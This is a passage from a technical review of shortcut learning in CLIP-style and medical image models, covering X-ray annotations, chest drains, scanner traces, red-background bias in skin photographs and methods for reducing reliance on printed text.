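An X-ray counted as affected if the ratio r was above 2. Of the 200 images, 123 (62%) were affected. The ratio averaged 57.5 for these images and 0.77 for the others. Among 200 images from the NIH collection, 79% were affected.

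To find out what drew the head's attention, they erased the top left corner of each X-ray and filled it in to resemble the surrounding tissue (inpainting). Attention to the centre rose by an average factor of 1.52 in the affected images and hardly changed in the others. Something in the corner had therefore been drawing attention away from the lungs, but this doesn't establish that the head reads text.

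### Does a corner-to-lung ratio measure reading?

The ratio can be high even on an X-ray with no text. The network divides each image into 196 patches, 36 of them in the centre. If a head gives 1% of its attention to the centre and spreads the other 99% evenly over the remaining 160 patches, each outer patch gets about 0.62% and each central patch about 0.028%, a ratio of 22. The head would count as strongly affected although it attends to the corner no more than to any other part of the border.

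The head's attention to the corner was also less extreme than one might infer from the ratio. In the affected images, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the attention. Each received 1.64% on average, compared with 0.51% if the head had treated all patches equally. The paper later describes the head as giving 34.6% of its attention to annotations in 62% of the images, but the 34.6% figure comes from one X-ray.

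Other results suggest that the head responds to contrast. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi covered the corner with a plain grey square instead of inpainting it, attention to the corner increased, although the square contained no text. Affected images also had more contrast in the corner than unaffected ones. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call the head a "corner-contrast detector" in some places and an "annotation-reader" in others, and the first term fits better.

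They don't report which of the 200 images have text in the top left corner, so it's unclear whether the affected images are the annotated ones. The NIH result adds to the doubt, because the head favoured the upper left corner in 79% of the images, while Kauffmann and colleagues' heatmaps placed the annotations mainly in the upper right. Some of those images may have marks on both sides, but the head could also be responding to a film edge or a dark background.

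Muhumuza and Kalenzi found similar heads in two other Vision Transformers, with affected rates of 80% and 88%. They chose the head to study in each network for its concentrated attention. Each network has well over a hundred heads, so it isn't surprising that one of them focuses on a corner.

To test whether the head reads the labels, researchers could replace each label with meaningless marks of the same size and contrast. If the head responded equally to the labels and the marks, it would be detecting contrast. Researchers could also move the label to another corner and check whether the attention follows it.

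### Redundant or irrelevant?

If the head gives a classifier a shortcut, switching it off (ablation) should change the diagnoses of affected X-rays more than those of the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested this in a version of the network that someone else had fine-tuned to recognise heart and lung conditions. The predicted condition changed in 6 of the 123 affected images (4.9%) and 4 of the 77 others (5.2%). In a second fine-tuned network, only one of 200 predictions changed.

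They attribute this to redundancy. If several parts of the network carry the same information about the label, the others can compensate for the loss of one head. They argue that ordinary tests of a model's output would then miss the shortcut entirely.

To support this, they switched off two more heads along with the first. Predictions changed in 9.8% of the affected images and 11.7% of the others, so the effect was still no larger in the affected images. They take this to confirm that the information is spread over more than these three heads.

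The result doesn't confirm that. They selected the two extra heads because their attention was concentrated, but didn't show that either one favours the corner. Both heads attend to nearby patches on average, and neither gave more than about 9% of its attention to any one patch. Removing the heads changed some predictions in both groups, but removing heads that have nothing to do with labels would also do this.

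A simpler explanation is that the diagnoses never depended on the label. A network can attend to a patch in one layer without using that information in its final output. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also do not report whether the head still focuses on the corner in the two classifiers they used for the ablation.

The numbers are also small. The 95% confidence interval for the share of changed predictions is about 2% to 10% for the affected images and 2% to 13% for the others, so a moderate difference between the groups could easily have gone unnoticed.

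Muhumuza and Kalenzi already had the images they needed to decide between the two explanations. They could have run the classifier on the X-rays with the corner inpainted and counted how many diagnoses changed. If erasing the label changed the diagnoses but switching off the head did not, other parts of the network must be carrying the information. If neither had any effect, the label would be irrelevant to that classifier. Their claim that output tests can't detect the problem is premature, because this is an output test and they don't report its result.

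### Fine-tuning on 200 X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi also fine-tuned the original network on 200 X-rays to see whether medical training would change the head. After they updated all 12 layers for 15 passes through the data, 121 of the 123 affected images (98.4%) stayed affected, and the total rose to 125.

They suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen the shortcut, since labels can help predict the diagnosis in the training data. But an increase of two images is negligible, and the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The head may have changed little because training on 200 images at a low learning rate barely altered the network's weights. Comparing it with the other 143 heads would show whether it changed unusually little.

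Another version of the experiment updated only the last two layers, and all but one of the affected images stayed affected. The attention of a head in layer 8 depends only on that layer and the ones before it, so changing the last two layers can't affect it, and this result is not evidence about the effect of fine-tuning. The one image that changed must have changed for another reason, such as a difference in how the software processed it.

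The experiment shows that a small amount of fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove a preference for the corner. Paul and colleagues' results with BiomedCLIP are more informative about the effect of training on millions of medical images, which this experiment can't show.

### A synthetic shortcut

An earlier study's results seem more hopeful. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) compared contrastive training with ordinary supervised training on chest X-rays with artificial watermarks.

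They assigned a symbol to each of five findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. During training, 81% of the X-rays had the correct symbols for the patient's findings, 9% had the symbols for all the findings the patient did not have, and 10% had no symbols. They trained one ResNet-50 to predict the five findings directly and another to match the X-rays to radiology reports, as CLIP does. Both were pretrained on ImageNet.

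Palepu and Beam tested the networks on three versions of 234 X-rays from another collection. The first version had no symbols. In the second, they added the symbol for a finding to every X-ray that showed the finding, and in the third, to every X-ray that did not. A network that relied completely on the symbols would have an AUC near 1 on the second version and near 0 on the third, where it would rank X-rays without the finding above those with it.

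They then fine-tuned both networks on about 2,200 X-rays without symbols and repeated the tests. The table gives the average AUC for the five findings.

| Network | No symbols | Correct symbols | Misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Contrastive | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Supervised, after fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Contrastive, after fine-tuning | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

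Before fine-tuning, both networks relied heavily on the symbols. The contrastive network did somewhat better with misleading symbols, but its AUC of 0.165 was far worse than guessing. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.648 but hardly helped the supervised network. A contrastive network that had never trained with symbols scored 0.819 on the same test after fine-tuning, so some of the reliance remained.

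Palepu and Beam think that training on reports reduces reliance on the symbols because reports contain more detail than five yes-or-no labels. Two patients with the same findings have the same symbols but different reports, so a contrastive network has to use something else to tell them apart. A supervised network can usually predict all five labels from the symbols alone. This explanation agrees with Bleeker and colleagues' finding that CLIP relies less on a shortcut when many pairs in a batch share it.

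However, the fine-tuning comparison was uneven. The supervised network kept its final layer, which had already learned to use the symbols. The contrastive network got a new final layer trained only on X-rays without symbols, so nothing in that training taught it to rely on them. This may explain part of the contrastive network's recovery. Giving the supervised network a new final layer too would have made the comparison fairer.

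### Why the results are compatible

Palepu and Beam's results are consistent with the finding that medical CLIP models respond to words. Palepu and Beam compared two ways of training on medical images, while Paul and colleagues compared medical models with a general one. A contrastive network can rely on a mark less than a supervised network does and still rely on it heavily.

The marks also differed from printed words. They were symbols with no meaning outside the experiment, and the radiology reports never mentioned them, so learning them helped the contrastive network less than reading words helps a model whose captions repeat those words. Palepu and Beam's networks also had to learn the symbols from scratch, whereas PubMedCLIP started from a model that could already recognize printed words.

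Training on X-rays without annotations, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi recommend, can keep a network from learning the shortcut, but it may not remove a shortcut the network has already learned. After 100 passes through the X-rays without symbols, Palepu and Beam's supervised network still had an AUC of only 0.012 with misleading symbols. A network gets no penalty for responding to a mark that never appears during fine-tuning.

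A network would probably unlearn its response to the marks only if they appeared equally often on training X-rays with and without the disease. A developer who starts from a model that already recognizes text therefore can't rely on removing text from the medical training images to prevent this response.

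## Shortcuts without printed text: chest drains, colour and scanner noise

Contrastive training can link an X-ray to its report through any visible feature that tends to accompany what the report describes. Chest drains, image colour and scanner noise can act as shortcuts just as printed words can, and erasing text from the images would not remove them.

### How a report can link a drain to a disease

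In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is usually easy to see on an X-ray, while the edge of the collapsed lung may be only a faint line. The radiologist's report is likely to mention both.

Suppose a batch contains two X-rays of collapsed lungs, one with the report "pneumothorax, chest drain in place" and the other with "new pneumothorax, no drain". As with the garbage trucks, an encoder that recognises the collapsed lung must also recognise the drain to tell the two images apart. Since many reports that mention a drain also mention a pneumothorax, training can pull images with drains toward captions about pneumothorax. The model may then match a new X-ray with "pneumothorax" because of the drain, even if the lung has fully expanded again.

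A model can learn a shortcut that the reports never mention if the shortcut predicts findings that they do mention. The symbols on the X-rays in Palepu and Beam's experiment predicted such findings. Bleeker and colleagues' digits were unrelated to what the photographs showed, which is probably why CLIP ignored them when the captions left them out.

In *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) tried to give models more precise feedback by training with a separate contrastive loss for each topic in a report. They used a language model to split the reports for 323,562 chest X-rays into 19 topics, with pneumothorax and chest drains as different topics. The average AUC was 0.868, compared with 0.717 for a model trained on whole reports.

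Pneumothorax remained a problem. The model recognised it on X-rays from another hospital with an AUC of 0.973, but its attention peaked inside the radiologists' marked area in only 10% of cases (95% confidence interval 0% to 30%). Drexel and colleagues suspect that the model used chest drains and differences between the two lungs, because the edge of a collapsed lung is barely visible at the resolution they used. They didn't test this explanation by removing the drains. Splitting up the reports doesn't stop drains and collapsed lungs from appearing in the same images.

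### Which studies show the cause?

Researchers have to control what image–text pairs contain to show that the pairs create a shortcut. Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) did this in *RaVL* with 620 fine-tuning datasets, each linking a visual feature to a word in the captions. In 100 datasets, the feature was a red rectangle on pictures of digits or clothes, and the word was a class name such as "three" or "sandal". The other 520 linked things that appear in ordinary photographs.

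They fine-tuned each model three times on every set and counted a shortcut as learned only if, in all three runs, the feature raised accuracy on the linked class and lowered it on another class by more than 10 percentage points. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder met this condition in 129 of 300 runs with the rectangle and 171 of 1,560 runs with ordinary photographs. A red rectangle is unrelated to sandals, so the fine-tuning data must have created that link. The lower rate for photographs suggests that many correlations in image–text data don't become strong shortcuts.

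Palepu and Beam's experiment provides similar evidence for X-rays. Their contrastive network, when trained without symbols on the images, had an AUC of 0.749 on plain X-rays and 0.737 on X-rays with misleading symbols. The AUC fell far more when the network was trained with symbols. Nothing else about the training differed, so the symbols in the training images must have caused the larger drop.

Studies of existing medical models mostly show that the models rely on shortcuts, but not where that reliance came from. Varma and colleagues found that PubMedCLIP's accuracy in recognising enlarged hearts was 15.3 percentage points higher when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible, but they did not trace this to its training captions. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that a general multimodal model separated abnormal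 chest X-rays from normal ones using pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already suspected a problem.

*MedSAE* (2025) provides weaker evidence because it examines what MedCLIP represents, not what its predictions depend on. The study split MedCLIP's embeddings into many features and used MedGemma to name them. MedGemma named one feature "Cardiac device placement and associated pulmonary edema", which combines a device with fluid in the lungs. If the name is accurate, removing the device from MedCLIP's embeddings might also remove some information about the edema.

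### Six chest X-ray models with and without drains

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested MedCLIP, BioViL, BioViL-T, MedImageInsight, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP. They measured general performance on 8,950 test images from MIMIC-CXR. For the drain test, they used the 25,596 test images in the NIH collection and drain annotations from the NEATX dataset. All tests were zero-shot, with captions such as "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings".

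They compared X-rays with and without drains using the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a model finds most cases of a disease with few false alarms. The score also depends on how common the disease is, so they adjusted it:

$$\text{adjusted AUPRC}=1-\frac{\log(\text{AUPRC})}{\log(r)}$$

Here r is the share of images with the disease. Random guessing gives an AUPRC of about r and an adjusted score of 0, while a perfect model scores 1.

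Five of the six models scored higher on the X-rays with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. The exception was CXR-CLIP, whose AUC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was 0.45, slightly worse than chance. The abstract says that all six did worse without drains, which contradicts the results section.

The comparison is hard to interpret. NEATX covers only X-rays with pneumothorax, so Sourget and colleagues trained a network to label drains in the X-rays without it. If every X-ray in a group has a drain, the drain can't help a model distinguish patients with pneumothorax from those without it. A model that responded only to drains would have an AUC of 0.5 in both groups.

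The higher scores could have another cause, since doctors tend to drain larger pneumothoraces, which may also be easier to see. The automatic labels may also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues used the same labels and list drains in 10,494 of the 22,931 test X-rays without pneumothorax (46%), which seems far too high for chest drains. If many of those images have no drain, the real drains in the pneumothorax images could still have helped the models.

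A cleaner test would remove the pneumothorax and leave the drain in place. *RadEdit* (2023) describes an image generator that can do this. In the X-ray collection it used, only 1% of images showed a drain without a pneumothorax, so the researchers made 629 more such images by editing out the pneumothorax and keeping the drain. If the six models still detected pneumothorax in these images, the drain would be a likely reason, provided the editing left no trace of the pneumothorax.

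### Information that a PCA plot misses

Sourget and colleagues also checked whether the embeddings contain a patient's sex, race and age. They first used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the embeddings along the two directions in which they vary most, and saw no clear grouping by any of the three attributes. But classifiers trained on the full embeddings could recover them. The table gives the average AUC for a linear classifier and for a small neural network with one hidden layer.

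| Model | Sex, linear | Sex, network | Race, network | Age, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BioViL | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

For example, suppose the two directions in a PCA plot have variances of 1 and 0.5. Along a third direction, women average 0.3 and men average −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. With equal numbers of women and men, the variance along the third direction is 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.10, so the plot doesn't show this direction. But if the values in each group are normally distributed, a linear classifier could use it to identify a patient's sex correctly about 99.9% of the time.

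A two-dimensional plot without clusters is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores a drain, a scanner or a printed label. As with the people in the fish photographs, an attribute that can be recovered from an embedding doesn't necessarily influence a classifier's decisions. For instance, MedCLIP's embeddings contain information about sex that a linear classifier could hardly use.

### Drains and scanners in the layers of MedCLIP

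Pedersen and colleagues looked for where in MedCLIP shortcuts appear. Its ResNet-50 image encoder processes an X-ray in 16 successive blocks. They froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each block, and a 17th on the encoder's final output. They did this for pneumothorax in the NIH collection and for pneumothorax and enlarged hearts in PadChest, a Spanish collection with images from two manufacturers' X-ray machines.

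Pedersen and colleagues measured each probe's confidence as |p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of disease. In an earlier study with planted shortcuts, noise spread over the whole image affected confidence in early layers, while a small red square affected it in later ones. They therefore expected drains, like the square, to affect confidence in later layers, and differences between scanners, like the noise, to affect it in early ones.

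For pneumothorax in the NIH images, confidence stayed low until block 13 and then rose, mainly for patients with the disease. The paper interprets this as a sign that the network picks up chest drains in its later layers. But confidence rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax whether or not they had a drain, so the later layers may instead have recognised the disease better. Confidence also doesn't show whether the network predicted pneumothorax, since probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both give a confidence of 0.4.

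For pneumothorax in PadChest, confidence peaked at block 3, which fits the pattern for scanner noise. However, the test set had only four pneumothorax cases from Imaging Dynamics, one of the two makers, and Imaging Dynamics images also have a printed "R".

The final probes' AUCs provide better evidence about the scanners:

| Task | All images | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, NIH | 0.839 | 0.840 (drain) | 0.812 (no drain) |
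| Enlarged heart, PadChest | 0.905 | 0.917 (Imaging Dynamics) | 0.893 (Philips) |
| Pneumothorax, PadChest | 0.875 | 0.852 (Imaging Dynamics) | 0.801 (Philips) |

For pneumothorax in PadChest, the AUC is higher for all images together than for either maker's images alone, so the probe must rank pairs of images from different makers especially well. Philips machines produced 78 of the 82 test X-rays with pneumothorax but only about half of those without it. Ranking the images by maker alone would give an AUC of about 0.73.

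Pedersen and colleagues' figures imply that a Philips X-ray with pneumothorax scored higher than a Philips X-ray without it in about 80% of comparisons, and higher than an Imaging Dynamics X-ray without it in at least 94%. The probe apparently gave Philips images higher scores generally. Scanner noise could explain this, but so could the missing "R" or a difference in how ill the patients were. The drain results show no similar pattern.

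All three final probes were poorly calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities did not match how often patients had the disease. Calibration was worst for pneumothorax in PadChest, where only 0.4% of patients had it. Poor calibration isn't specific to shortcuts, because having too few positive examples can also cause it.

Pedersen and colleagues chose MedCLIP partly because its zero-shot probabilities in Sourget and colleagues' study were all close to 0.5, although a model that relies on shortcuts should be overconfident. The calculation may explain why the probabilities were so close to 0.5. Sourget and colleagues converted two cosine similarities into probabilities and don't mention a temperature. Without one, a difference of 0.05 between the cosines gives a probability of only 51%, compared with 99% at a temperature of 0.01.

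Pedersen and colleagues also inspected some images by hand. Of the five NIH images they checked for drains, three showed a drain but were labelled "no drain". They also found a plain grey image in the NIH collection. In PadChest, they found duplicates, patients with conflicting records of their sex and an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but such errors make small differences between the drain groups hard to trust.

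### Red skin photographs

Colour can be a shortcut too. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) studied WhyLesionCLIP, the skin model that also made more errors on images with added words. They trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. The training set had 3,629 photographs of melanoma and 4,000 of other lesions.

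To find out what the classifier used, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here v_j is a direction, a_j is its strength in a particular image and b is a fixed offset. The autoencoder had 30,000 directions and used at most 64 for any image. Each direction's estimated contribution to an output y was its strength multiplied by the rate at which y changes with that strength, a_j × ∂y/∂a_j. Two of the most influential directions for "not melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds.

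They then doubled the red channel of the test photographs, up to the maximum brightness, and ran the classifier again.

| | Original photographs | More red |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 74.3% | 71.4% |

The share of melanomas the classifier missed rose from 19.5% to 40.1%, but the average fell by only about three points, so overall accuracy would hide most of the problem.

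Doubling the red channel changes the lesion as well as the background, so the test shows that the classifier's output depends on colour, but not that it depends on the background alone. The test also doesn't show whether WhyLesionCLIP learned to record redness from its captions or whether the link to "not melanoma" came from the classifier's own training photographs. In tests on ordinary photographs, Dreyer and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was less sensitive to such correlations than linear classifiers trained on image embeddings. A downstream classifier can therefore strengthen a shortcut that has little effect in the base model.

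### Repairing the classifier

Dreyer and colleagues repaired the melanoma classifier without changing WhyLesionCLIP. They took photographs of lesions other than melanoma and subtracted the average embedding of those with a weak red signal from the average of those with a strong one. The result, u, is a direction in the embedding space that represents redness. During training, they moved each embedding x a random distance along it:

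$$x'=x+\alpha\,(p-0.5)\,u$$

Here p is a random number between 0 and 1, and α sets the size of the change. They used α = 0.5, so an embedding moved by at most a quarter of the difference between the two averages.

If the classifier has weights w, the change adds α(p − 0.5)(w·u) to its score. This term is random noise unrelated to the diagnosis, and it raises the average loss of a logistic classifier. Training can reduce the noise by making w·u smaller, which gives redness less weight.

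With the repaired classifier, adding red lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. Larger values of α made the classifier even more stable. One of the red directions now counted slightly toward melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this reasonable if the direction responds to the lesion itself, since some melanomas are red. A very large α could remove this useful information too.

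The repair requires retraining only a linear classifier, with no new photographs. But someone has to discover the shortcut first, and WhyLesionCLIP still encodes redness, so the next classifier built on it may have the same problem.

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced WhyLesionCLIP, uses a more general restriction. Its classifier receives only the estimated answers to clinical questions, such as whether an X-ray shows hazy areas in the lung. The researchers tested it on ten datasets in which the link between the diagnosis and a factor such as hospital, sex or age was reversed between training and testing. On the reversed test data, it outperformed fine-tuned networks by an average of 41.8% for X-rays and 22.9% for skin photographs.

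This doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut in advance. But separate linear classifiers estimate the answers from image embeddings, and these classifiers can learn shortcuts too. One meant to detect the edge of a collapsed lung might still respond to the chest drain.

### Compression, cameras and hospitals

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues tested 47 image encoders and found that many record how a photograph was processed and what kind of camera took it. A linear classifier using embeddings from the best CLIP-style models could identify which of six JPEG compression levels an image had. Its accuracy was over 80%, compared with about 17% for guessing.

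Researchers tested for camera traces by covering 90% of each photograph, so that its subject could not reveal the type of camera. For most CLIP-style models, a classifier could still distinguish smartphones from other cameras with over 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. SigLIP models encoded less information about the camera.

These traces also affect which photographs have similar embeddings. In one large CLIP model, an average of 70.1% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera. The figure was 58.6% for a SigLIP model and 54.0% for DINOv2, which learns without captions. Some of this could reflect what people photograph with each type of camera, so Ramos and colleagues also took 730 pairs of photographs, capturing the same scene in each pair with a smartphone and an older digital camera.

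Given one photograph, the models had to find another of the same scene, taken with a different type of camera, among photographs of other scenes. Some models ranked the correct photograph first almost every time when the wrong ones came from the same type of camera as the correct one. For one of these models, the success rate fell below 85% when the wrong photographs instead came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. The shared camera type must have made those wrong photographs seem more similar to it.

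Ramos and colleagues suggest that CLIP-style models keep these traces because their training alters the images very little. Models such as DINOv2 learn from heavily altered copies of each image, which makes compression and colour less reliable clues. In a further experiment, CLIP-style models trained with such alterations kept less information about processing and cameras. This supports their explanation, although they say they can't be certain of the cause in existing models.

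They tested general models rather than medical ones, but hospitals also process images differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined models for microscope slides. In all but one model, whether two images had neighbouring embeddings depended more on the hospital they came from than on the type of cancer.

Training with captions doesn't always make this worse. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), the two pathology models trained with text, CONCH and KEEP, encoded less information about the hospital than every model trained on images alone. Captions about tissue may have steered training toward biological features, but the models also differ in their training images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text.

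### What erasing printed text would leave

Erasing the labels from Kauffmann and colleagues' COVID-19 X-rays would leave the other differences between the two collections, and a classifier trained on the erased images might rely more on those differences. Switching off the parts of a model that process text would probably have the same limitation, since the model could still detect a red background or a plastic tube.

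Each of these shortcuts needs its own remedy. Researchers can compress and resize all images in the same way, but they can't paint over a drain without hiding part of the lung that a doctor needs to see. They would need more X-rays that show a drain without a pneumothorax, or a pneumothorax without a drain. For scanners, they would need similar rates of disease in the images from each machine. In PadChest, 219 of the 248 training X-rays with pneumothorax came from Philips machines, and removing the "R" from the other maker's images would not correct that imbalance.

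## Removing text features from the base model

Researchers can change a trained CLIP model so that it responds less to printed text, instead of erasing the text from every image. Unlike filtering the training data, this doesn't require training a new model from scratch. But it can only work well if the model's ability to read is at least partly separate from its ability to recognise objects. Otherwise, removing the ability to read would also damage object recognition.

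### Are reading and object recognition separable?

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found that CLIP's abilities to recognize things and to read their names overlap but are mostly separable. They printed the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes on plain white backgrounds and used CLIP's image encoder to match photographs with these images. The match was correct for 10.6% of the photographs, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so CLIP's embeddings of a pictured thing and its printed name have something in common.

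CLIP can also read random strings of letters. Given a picture of one, it picked the right string out of 20,000 in 61.8% of cases, compared with 76.4% for real English words. Random strings don't correspond to any object, so CLIP must be able to recognise letters without relying on a word's meaning.

Materzyńska and colleagues then looked for the directions in the embedding space that CLIP uses for reading. They trained a matrix W that turns each embedding z, which has 512 numbers, into a shorter one:

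$$z'=Wz,\qquad WW^{\top}\approx I$$

The condition on the right makes W an orthogonal projection, which keeps the part of an embedding that lies along certain directions and removes the part perpendicular to them. For example, two images might have the embeddings (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), where the first two numbers describe the objects and the third describes a printed word that appears in both images. Their cosine similarity is 0.64. A projection that discards the third number leaves (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), which have a similarity of 0.

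They first trained W to keep only the information that helps match pictures of words with the typed words. With just 64 directions, CLIP read better than the original model. With these directions alone, it recognised only 1% of ImageNet photographs, although this version of the training did not require W to discard information about objects. This is the best evidence that reading is largely separate from recognising objects in CLIP.

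They also trained the opposite projection, which keeps 256 directions and is meant to ignore text. Training pulls the embedding of a photograph and that of a copy with a string printed on it together, and pushes the copy's embedding away from the string's. They used ImageNet photographs to which software had added English words or random letters. The table gives the results for this projection, using real words wherever the test involves matching words.

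| Task | Original CLIP | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a photograph | 56.7% | 50.4% |
| Recognise a photograph with a string printed on it | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| Match a picture of a word with the typed word | 76.3% | 1.4% |
| Match a photograph that has a printed word with a picture of that word | 98.9% | 9.1% |
| Match a photograph that has a printed word with the same photograph without it | 90.0% | 97.8% |

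The projection removed most of CLIP's ability to read, but Materzyńska and colleagues go too far in calling the separation clean. Adding a string to an image still lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, compared with 24 before the projection, though some of this drop may come from the letters covering part of the object. The projection also made CLIP worse at recognising ordinary photographs. Discarding half of the directions might do that even if none of them had anything to do with text. Testing a random projection of the same size would show how much of the loss this explains.

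The projection reduces accuracy more on images unlike those in the training data. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, tested it on ten image collections, and average accuracy fell from 61.6% to 49.5%. Accuracy at identifying car models fell from 58.7% to 40.3%. X-rays differ from ImageNet photographs even more than photographs of cars do, so a projection for a medical model would probably need medical training images.

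### Naming the written word

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, provide further evidence that CLIP's embeddings record both the object and the text. They printed a wrong class name on each of 500 ImageNet photographs and asked CLIP to choose between two captions, such as "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog". Adding two captions that also mentioned the writing, such as "an image of a cat with a word dog written on top of it", improved accuracy by 30% for a smaller CLIP model and by 58% for a larger one.

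To see why removing text features can work, suppose a photograph shows a cat and the printed word "dog". Suppose also that the cat adds 0.10 to the photograph's similarity to any caption that mentions a cat, and the printed word adds 0.15 to its similarity to any caption that mentions a dog or the word "dog".

| Caption | Similarity |
|---|---|
| An image of a cat | 0.10 |
| An image of a dog | 0.15 |
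| An image of a cat with the word "dog" written on it | 0.25 |
| An image of a dog with the word "dog" written on it | 0.15 |

CLIP picks the dog caption when given only the first two captions, but picks the cat when given all four, because only one of the four describes both the animal and the writing. The image embedding is the same in both cases.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image encoder extracts complete information and isn't at fault. This conclusion is too strong, since telling a cat from a dog doesn't require complete information. The method also requires someone to know which word is in the image. New captions make no difference to a downstream classifier that uses only image embeddings.

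### Deleting the feature maps that respond to text

Kauffmann and colleagues tried to repair the CLIP model that had mistaken other vehicles with a logo for garbage trucks. From an early layer of the model's ResNet, they deleted the feature maps that responded most to text, where each feature map records where in the image a particular pattern appears. They then measured the accuracy of truck classifiers built on the altered embeddings, using the same 400 test images as before.

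| Feature maps deleted | Original images | With a logo added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Deleting a single feature map recovered 13 of the 18 correct answers lost when the logo was added. With ten maps deleted, the logo made no difference to accuracy. With twenty deleted, the logo still made no difference, but the classifier got only 325 of the 400 images right, barely more than the unmodified model got right with the logo.

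These figures come from the table in the preprint's supplement. The supplement's text gives CLIP's original accuracy as 86.6% instead of 85.0%. If the higher figure is correct, the repair was slightly less complete than the table suggests.

The deleted feature maps can't have detected whole words, because in OpenAI's code each value in the layer's 64 maps depends on a square of only 11 by 11 pixels. That is enough to detect a thin stroke or a sharp corner, but not a word in a logo. The repair probably worked by removing fine detail that later layers need to recognise the logo, whether or not they use its text.

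This could make the method riskier for medical images. A filter that responds to the strokes of letters might also respond to the edge of a collapsed lung or the outline of a rib. The truck photographs can't show whether deleting the filter would harm a diagnosis.

The preprint reports no such repair for PubMedCLIP, so the result for trucks isn't evidence that deleting feature maps would fix the COVID-19 classifier. Kauffmann and colleagues also tested only one kind of logo and didn't compare their results with those from deleting randomly chosen maps.

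The method would be simple to try on PubMedCLIP, because the version in the COVID-19 experiment has the same architecture as the repaired CLIP model. Researchers could delete the same number of text-sensitive maps, recompute the embeddings of the X-rays, train a new classifier and count the false positives among the 25 negative GitHub images. If the count fell well below ten, and deleting random maps had no such effect, the text-sensitive features were probably part of the cause of the false positives.

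### Blending two sets of weights

Another approach is to train CLIP to ignore misleading words. The difficulty is that fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, reduce this problem with a method called PAINT. They fine-tune the image encoder and then blend its new weights with the old ones:

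$$\theta_{\text{patched}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 afterwards, α = 0.35 gives a patched weight of 0.235. Researchers choose α by testing several blends on both the new task and a task the model already does well. This requires no further training.

To make CLIP less vulnerable to misleading words, Ilharco and colleagues used software to print wrong class names on photographs of scenes, then fine-tuned CLIP on these images for 2,000 steps of 128 images each. They tested the patched model on 110 real photographs of objects with misleading notes attached. A large CLIP model's accuracy on these photographs rose by 41 percentage points, although none of the objects were among the classes in the fine-tuning data. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point.

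PAINT may work less well on the models used in this area of medicine. Ilharco and colleagues found it less effective on small models than on large ones, and less effective on ResNets than on Vision Transformers of similar size. The PubMedCLIP encoder in the COVID-19 experiment is a ResNet. When Azuma and Matsui applied PAINT to a smaller Vision Transformer, accuracy on the same 110 photographs rose only from 50.0% to 58.2%. They also used different training images, so model size may not be the only reason for the smaller gain.

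### Adding a learned word to the prompt

Azuma and Matsui's method, Defense-Prefix, leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. It inserts an artificial word before the class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". Training adjusts only the vector for this word. The new caption is meant to match pictures of dogs but not pictures of the word "dog".

The training images are photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, each with a copy that has a wrong class name printed on it. The loss has two parts:

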